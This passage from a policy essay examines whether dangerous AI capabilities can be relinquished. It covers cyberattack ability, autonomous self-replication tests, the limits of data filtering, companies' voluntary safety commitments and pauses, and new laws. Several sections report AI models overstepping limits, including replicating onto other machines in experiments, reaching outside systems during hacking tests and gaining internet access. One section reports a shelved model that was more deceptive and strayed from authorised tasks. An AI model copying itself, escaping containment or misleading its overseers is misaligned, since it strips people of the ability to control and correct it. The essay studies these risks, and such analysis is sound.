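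Detecting a dangerous capability is comparatively easy, because a model either solves a test problem or doesn't. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models completed apprentice-level security tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks requiring more than ten years' experience. In 2026 it reported that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to carry out one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

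Leaving out the ability to find security flaws would make a model much less useful, because a model that writes good code has to notice mistakes in code, and some of those mistakes are security flaws. Defenders would also lose a useful tool. In August 2025, at the final of a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them.

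As WannaCry showed, many people install fixes late, so speeding up both sides does not necessarily help defenders. Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. Let *a* be the time attackers need to turn it into a working attack, *f* the time defenders need to write a fix, and *i* the time users then take to install it. A typical computer is exposed for

*f* + *i* − *a*

days. If attackers need 30 days, defenders need 20 and users take 40, that is 30 days. Now let AI cut both the attack and the fix to a single day while users are as slow as before. The exposure rises to 40 days, although defenders are working twenty times faster.

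If defenders get the AI first, a head start of *h* days reduces the exposure by *h* days, so a lead of 40 days would remove it in this example. Defenders may also win in the long run, because they can check new software before releasing it. The danger is greatest in the years when AI is good at finding flaws and the world still runs on old, unchecked code.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) seems to address this race between attackers and defenders. A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that people want to rule out whatever its benefits, and one of the call's examples is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This example focuses on what matters, but a developer would struggle to obey it because whether a model crosses the line depends partly on how quickly hospitals and power companies update their computers.

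### Autonomous replication

The closest AI equivalent to the nanotechnologists' rule dates from March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerns replication, and says that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side, Chinese officials responded enthusiastically.

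The Global Call, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, made a similar proposal to governments, asking them to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including George Church, who also signed the warning about mirror bacteria. The signers did not endorse any particular line. Replication "without explicit human authorization" appears only as an example, and the organisers left the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats.

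An AI system can depend on something like the artificial "vitamin" in the Foresight guidelines. It cannot copy itself without access to its own parameters, which a company can keep on guarded computers, and a large model also needs expensive chips to run. Publishing the parameters removes the first barrier, and small models that run on cheap hardware weaken the second.

Leaving the dangerous capability out is the harder problem. A replicator that can live in the wild needs special machinery with few other uses, but an AI system could copy itself using ordinary skills such as renting a computer, moving files, installing programs and paying bills. Companies are selling AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because the agents can do such things, so removing the skills would leave little worth selling.

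The wording of the Beijing statement adds to the difficulty because it rules out systems "able to" replicate without approval. A system that can copy itself when its owner asks can presumably also do so unasked, so the ban would cover many ordinary agents. A ban on the act of replicating without approval would be much narrower, but it would apply only once something had gone wrong. The biologists who oppose mirror bacteria solved a similar problem by stopping a few steps short of creating them. AI developers can't easily do that, because the capabilities that lead up to self-replication are part of the products they sell.

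Another red line in the Beijing statement is meant to keep violations detectable. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is able or likely to cross the other red lines. This rule is sensible, but it is as hard to test as any other rule about an AI's motives.

### What replication tests measure

Most tests of self-replication measure parts of the process in simplified settings. The UK AI Security Institute says success rates on its tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, and that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. One of its test suites, RepliBench, covers 20 groups of tasks. The institute reports that in an early round, the best model could usually complete 15 of them at least once in ten tries, but only 9 in their hardest versions. Every model failed the identity checks that financial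 firms require. By the autumn of 2025, models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on other computers and staying there. The institute cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

Scores on the individual steps of a task can mislead in either direction. Suppose replication takes four independent steps. A model that manages each step 60 percent of the time will complete all four in only about 13 percent of attempts. If it improves to 90 percent on each step, it will complete all four about 66 percent of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore quickly turn a rare success into a common one. Even at 60 percent per step, the model would have about a 75 percent chance of completing all four steps at least once in ten tries.

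Researchers have since tested the whole process. In May 2026, Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described an experiment in which a model broke into a deliberately vulnerable computer and copied itself there. In October, Anthropic published tests that also left out some security measures. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. According to Reuters, models with under 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the process, though Anthropic's researchers thought small models might be only months from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, signed the Global Call.

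Critics replied that the experiments did not show self-replication, because they were too simple and the model in control had been running elsewhere (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The objection is partly fair, since a model that spreads only while a larger computer directs it resembles the broadcast architecture, and somebody could stop it by switching off the source. But the tests of stronger models suggest that the remaining barriers have more to do with security and hardware than with the models' ability.

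In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they found on it pointed in opposite directions. They covered only models available up to mid-2025, so their rating is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Their more lasting point is that good evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, because the most realistic test of whether an AI system can spread across the internet would be to let it try.

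### Why general training makes abilities hard to leave out

AI developers choose the training data, the size of the model and the amount of training, and then test the model to find out what it can do. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". Their example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019. It still learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in those pages.

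Tests at release can miss abilities that appear later, when other people add tools or software that breaks a task into steps. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best such additions raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40 percent. A developer might honestly report that a model lacks some dangerous capability and be wrong six months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

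How easily an ability can be removed also depends on where it comes from. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a limited set of documents, which a filter can find. The skills needed to find flaws and to replicate come from text about programming, computers and business in general. To filter those skills out, developers would have to delete much of what makes the model useful, and the model might still work out some of what was removed. Kaczynski's argument about entangled technology therefore applies far better to general AI than it did to nanotechnology.

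### The case that narrow limits can work

This is probably too pessimistic. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though larger models might be expected to fill in the gaps a filter leaves. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. But the largest models in both studies were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which can also search the web and reason at length about what they find.

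Developers may be able to keep a dangerous capability while withholding it from most users. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which developers can remove. Developers could then give the complete version to trusted researchers and the reduced one to everybody else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could similarly filter dangerous knowledge out of its model and let trusted users connect the model to a separate database of that knowledge.

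Another option is to build specialised systems. A model that only predicts protein structures cannot rent a server or write an attack on a bank. Drexler, who had come to prefer specialised factories to self-copying assemblers, proposed in 2019 that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from a collection of specialised services. The engineering argument is attractive for both nanotechnology and AI, but AI companies have already found general models convenient for thousands of different jobs, and a general agent can operate the specialised tools.

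Restricting access looks like the most practical option for capabilities that developers cannot leave out. For flaw-finding, it could give defenders the head start they need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. That is much longer than the 40 days in the example above, though some computers go unpatched for years. Guarding the parameters also limits replication, which was the vitamin's intended purpose.

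But restricting access is not relinquishment, because a company has still built the dangerous capability and holds it, and everyone else depends on that company's security and judgement. The restriction also stops working when another developer publishes an equally capable model. Of these measures, only filtering biological knowledge resembles what Kurzweil had in mind, and it won't last without controls on data.

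The table compares the AI cases with the experiments that biologists deferred in 1974 and 1975.

| Capability | Naming | Detection | Omission at tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons knowledge | Fair: a clear core with disputed edges | Fair: quizzes are cheap, but real help to novices is hard to measure | Fair: filtering costs little, but anyone with the right data can undo it cheaply |
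| Finding software flaws | Poor: attackers and defenders use the same skill | Good: models pass or fail clear tasks | Poor: developers would lose good coding and a defensive tool |
| Autonomous replication | Fair: easy to state, but the wording catches ordinary agents | Poor to fair: tests are partial or simplified | Poor: the skills are those of any useful agent |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Good: a short list of experiments | Fair: scientists knew what they were doing, but nobody inspected | Good: a delay of months while other work continued |

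## AI companies' voluntary commitments and how far they were kept

AI developers can rarely leave a dangerous capability out of a general model, so they have mostly promised to take precautions when one appears. These promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public pledges to follow safety practices that no law requires. Companies have kept many of the easier promises they have made since 2023. The most demanding was to stop work on a model they could not make safe. Anthropic was the first major company to promise this, and its commitment lasted less than three years.

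### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities before release, which is called red-teaming
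- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise audio and images made by AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
- work on problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies also accepted a general duty to make sure their products were safe before introducing them, but nobody defined "safe", and none of the eight commitments named a capability that the companies would give up. A company could have found that its model gave some help to someone trying to make a weapon, told the government, and released the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

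The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could sign without having any model it applied to. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

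### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting policies of this kind. Anthropic published its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous ability and the level that worries it. One example is being able to give somebody with a basic scientific education significant help in making a biological weapon.
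2. It decides in advance what safeguards a model at that level would need against theft and misuse.
3. It tests its models during training and before release, and compares the results with the stated level.
4. If a model is clearly below the level, work continues. Otherwise the company puts the safeguards in place, and if they are not ready, it stops training or delays the release until they are.

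The last step, pausing, is a conditional form of relinquishment, because the company gives up the capability only until it can handle it safely. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

A pause of this kind would be less fine-grained than Kurzweil's ban on wild replicators. A model that crosses the risk threshold for biology can also translate contracts and write software, and the company would have to withhold those abilities too, because developers cannot easily separate them from the dangerous one.

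A model may also reach a dangerous level of ability between two tests, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. In 2023 it planned to test a model each time the effective computing used in training (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold where a model would still need six times as much effective computing to reach the dangerous level. A model that passed one test would then still be short of that level by a factor of at least 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 at the next. This works only if the tests bring out everything a model can do and developers can predict how its abilities grow with computing, and neither is guaranteed.

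Anthropic used the procedure in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Anthropic deserves credit for acting without waiting for proof. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, removed some sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the company had to guard against, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic met its security standard or relaxed it.

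### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

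Conditional relinquishment became an international norm on paper within eight months of Anthropic's policy. But each company chose its own thresholds and tests, and no government could punish a breach.

Four AI developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British government's testers that access.

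### What the companies took from biology

In version 1.0 of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic described its AI safety levels as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. American health agencies introduced those four levels in 1984, drawing partly on the physical containment levels in the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, which had grown out of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Anthropic's levels can therefore be traced back to Asilomar, although the link runs through a laboratory safety manual.

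There is no comparable evidence that the companies drew on Kurzweil or the Foresight Institute. The White House and Seoul commitments resemble the earlier proposals, but people facing similar problems can arrive at similar answers independently.

Anthropic's scheme and the biologists' both require more protection as the estimated danger rises, and both postpone work for which no adequate protection exists yet. They differ most in when people find out how dangerous the work is. In 1975, a biologist could usually classify an experiment before performing it, based on the organisms whose DNA it would combine. An AI company has to at least partly train a model before it can measure what the model can do, so a dangerous model may already be running on the company's computers by the time it knows which safeguards it needed.

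The biologists also had an outside judge, the NIH, whereas under the voluntary AI policies the company that wants to release a model decides whether it is safe enough.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for answers in material the 16 companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. Two members of the team independently judged all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

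The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies kept their commitments best where doing so also served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helped advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for giving the government non-public information, and only they had tested for every kind of risk that the commitments listed.

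The companies scored worst on the security of model parameters, where eleven got zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, which must be a mistake, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds the average cannot exceed 21 percent.) If the failing is real, it is important, because most ways of restricting a dangerous capability depend on preventing theft of the parameters. But a zero meant only that Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Some of the eleven also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

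Other scores were too generous. The average score for labelling AI-made content was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms keeps it from detecting some abuse.

The total also has the same weakness as the Foresight Institute's scorecards. A company earned as much for supporting the education of students and workers as for limiting access to its models' parameters. For someone worried about catastrophe, a few of the 30 answers matter more than the average.

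It is harder still to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The first seven signers also did better than those who joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they have done about it and what they changed. The White House did not set up any such reporting in 2023.

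### The ratings of July 2026

The newest independent rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public material and a survey that five of the companies completed.

According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4, or a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in the category for preventing human extinction or loss of control was a C-.

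Unlike Wang and colleagues' scores, these grades reflect the reviewers' judgement of whether a company's practices were good enough, so a company that kept a set of weak promises perfectly could still fail. The institute is also a campaigner and organised the 2017 principles and the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but it left the grading to outsiders. It hopes that publishing the grades will create reputational pressure that offsets some of the commercial pressure to neglect safety.

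In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) interviewed two people behind the index about promises that companies had withdrawn. One of them, Sabina Nong, who led the work of collecting evidence, said that Anthropic had once promised to pause unilaterally when its models crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards, but would now consider pausing only if its competitors did too. OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and the report found that Google DeepMind and Meta had entirely cancelled their pledges to pause.

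### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were pressing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and that one company probably could not achieve some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models alone. It would keep publishing risk assessments of its models and its goals for reducing those risks.

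This argument resembles Max More's claim that unilateral relinquishment amounts to unilateral disarmament. It has some force, since Anthropic's absence would not have stopped OpenAI or Google. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its promise to stop had little value unless it bound the company when stopping was expensive.

Nong told Krishan that companies would "take back their promises more and more". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, was more sympathetic to the people inside the companies, whom he described as trapped in a race. He wanted binding standards for everyone. The reviewers wanted companies to restore the unconditional promise to pause, and to push for legislation.

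Several AI companies relaxed their promises to pause while their models were becoming more dangerous by the companies' own measures. The biologists relaxed their rules as the evidence became reassuring, but they never faced alarming evidence and might have done no better if they had.

Anthropic did keep a narrower promise at about the same time. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models, because it would not allow them to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and it lost the contract. This is some evidence that a company will give up revenue to keep a narrow rule, but a defence contract is worth far less to Anthropic than remaining a leading AI developer.

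The episode also shows how much a narrow rule can leave out. The Washington Post had reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Nong objected that the company had defined its limits by type of use rather than outcome.

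### Why rival companies find it harder than biologists did

In the biological cases, compliance depended on an expected penalty that outweighed the gain from breaking the rules. AI companies rarely face such a penalty. A biologist could lose a laboratory's grants, but a company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks its reputation, and it can avoid even being accused of a breach by rewriting the commitment first.

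Each biology laboratory also knew that the NIH, their common funder, was imposing the same delay on most of its American rivals, so obeying the rules did not mean falling far behind. No single customer or investor can give OpenAI and Anthropic that assurance. The sums at stake in AI are also much larger. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

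How much a pause hurts a company depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for two weeks, it is still ahead, but if it stops for nine months, it falls six months behind. A promise to pause until safeguards are ready has no time limit. Keeping it does the company little harm when the safeguards are nearly finished, but is ruinous when nobody knows how to build them, which is when a pause matters most.

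If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can keep their promises indefinitely without pausing. They need an agreed trigger for pausing and someone to decide when it has occurred. According to Krishan, the index's reviewers found neither in the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

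He has an obvious interest in believing this claim, but it is plausible for practices that cost little compared with the value of a good engineer. Several companies did publish safety frameworks after Anthropic's. The claim is less plausible for a long pause, which would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits. Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

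### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a unilateral pause in its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability.

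OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The 2025 version of that framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the August pause came fairly close to what a capability threshold is meant to produce.

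OpenAI acted only after a model had escaped, and it was rewriting its safety rules while applying them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The pause lasted about two weeks. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

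OpenAI stopped a wider range of work later that month, suspending both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are containment measures in the biologists' sense, but OpenAI introduced them after the first escapes, whereas the biologists had agreed on theirs beforehand.

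In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

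This is probably the clearest case of an AI company giving up something valuable because of its own safety rules. The sacrifice was fairly small, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after customers would have received its predecessor. It also depended on the tests catching the problem, and a model better at deception might have passed them.

All of these interruptions were short enough for OpenAI to stay among the leaders, so we cannot infer from them whether it would accept a pause that made it lose that position. OpenAI has argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company proposed that developers agree on successive limits and go past each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would assess how well people can monitor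 a model. OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

### Whether slowing automated AI research is narrow

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design and train their successors. People fear that this could turn into recursive self-improvement, the accelerating process Kurzweil described, and leave humans unable to keep up.

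The letter resembles the biologists' 1974 request more than the 2023 pause letter does, because many of its signers would have to live with the result. But Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories and could stop their own experiments. Most of the employees who signed the letter could not stop their companies' work, and they asked a government to prepare for a slowdown instead of starting one.

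Giving up automated AI research looks narrow at first. People could still use AI in medicine, sell existing models and do AI research themselves. On the three tests for a separable capability, though, it has some of the same problems as autonomous replication:

- Naming: AI agents already write code, run it and pass tasks to other agents, as Nong points out. It's hard to say where assistance ends and automated research begins.
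- Detection: The work takes place inside a company's own systems, so outsiders cannot see it unless they have access to those systems.
- Omission: A company that gives up automated research will improve all its models more slowly, including the ones that help doctors and programmers.

The last point makes the sacrifice broad in its effects even if the rule is narrow, unlike a ban on wild replicators.

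A ban on full recursive self-improvement, with no human in the loop, would be a fairly narrow prohibition on one way of doing research. A general slowdown is closer to broad relinquishment, though partial and temporary. Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. His November essay has separate principles for the ban and the slowdown.

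### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei's November plan has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a government role in pacing the most advanced models, including the power to block risky training. For the speed limit, he suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one.

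Suppose the first generation takes 180 days to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The building times (180, 90, 45 days and so on) add up to less than 360 days however many generations there are, so ten generations would arrive within a year. If there were a 90-day wait between generations, the nine waits would add 810 days, and the tenth generation would arrive after more than three years.

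The wait would hardly affect a company that needed two years to build each model, but it would greatly slow one that needed only a week, which is sensible for a rule aimed at runaway improvement. However, a company might get around the rule by making fewer but larger leaps, or by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as "much stronger". Evaluators inside the company would be essential for spotting either.

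Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable, and he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. This statement is much vaguer than the promise the company dropped in February, which had stated levels and tests. But Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it has also delayed some training.

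David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit, according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is winning the race, and a rule that slows everyone down could help the leader stay in front. Small companies might also struggle to pay for audits and embedded evaluators.

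A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good idea. Lawmakers could partly address the objection by applying the rules only to companies that spend very large sums on training. The plan would also give the government power over Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to want. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, although their companies would compete with Anthropic under the same rules.

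Karpf draws the opposite lesson from Anthropic's commercial interests and doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Sacks had welcomed self-policing two months earlier. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

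Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that Amodei asks for too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate that agreement. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a domestic speed limit is not enough, but it could still be useful while governments negotiate, and the inspection arrangements might carry over into a treaty.

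### From promises to law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, made some of the voluntary commitments legal duties. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, as Joy had hoped a professional code would.

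SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable in court, but only until the company changes them. A company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, which it did less than two months after the law took effect. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with what a leading AI company could gain from a breach.

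The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and go ahead only if a model stays within it. This works like a capability threshold, with the companies still doing much of the judging.

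Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum for a single violation in California. These powers apply to every company that wants European customers, so they come closer than any voluntary commitment to what the NIH provided, which was a penalty that applied to all competitors.

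A drawback of legal force is that companies may promise less when they can be held to it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, covering practices that go beyond what the law requires. The separation may simply be a drafting choice, since the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal definitions and computing thresholds that the company's own policy does not need. But it also leaves OpenAI freer to weaken the voluntary part, where a promise to stop would be most likely to appear.
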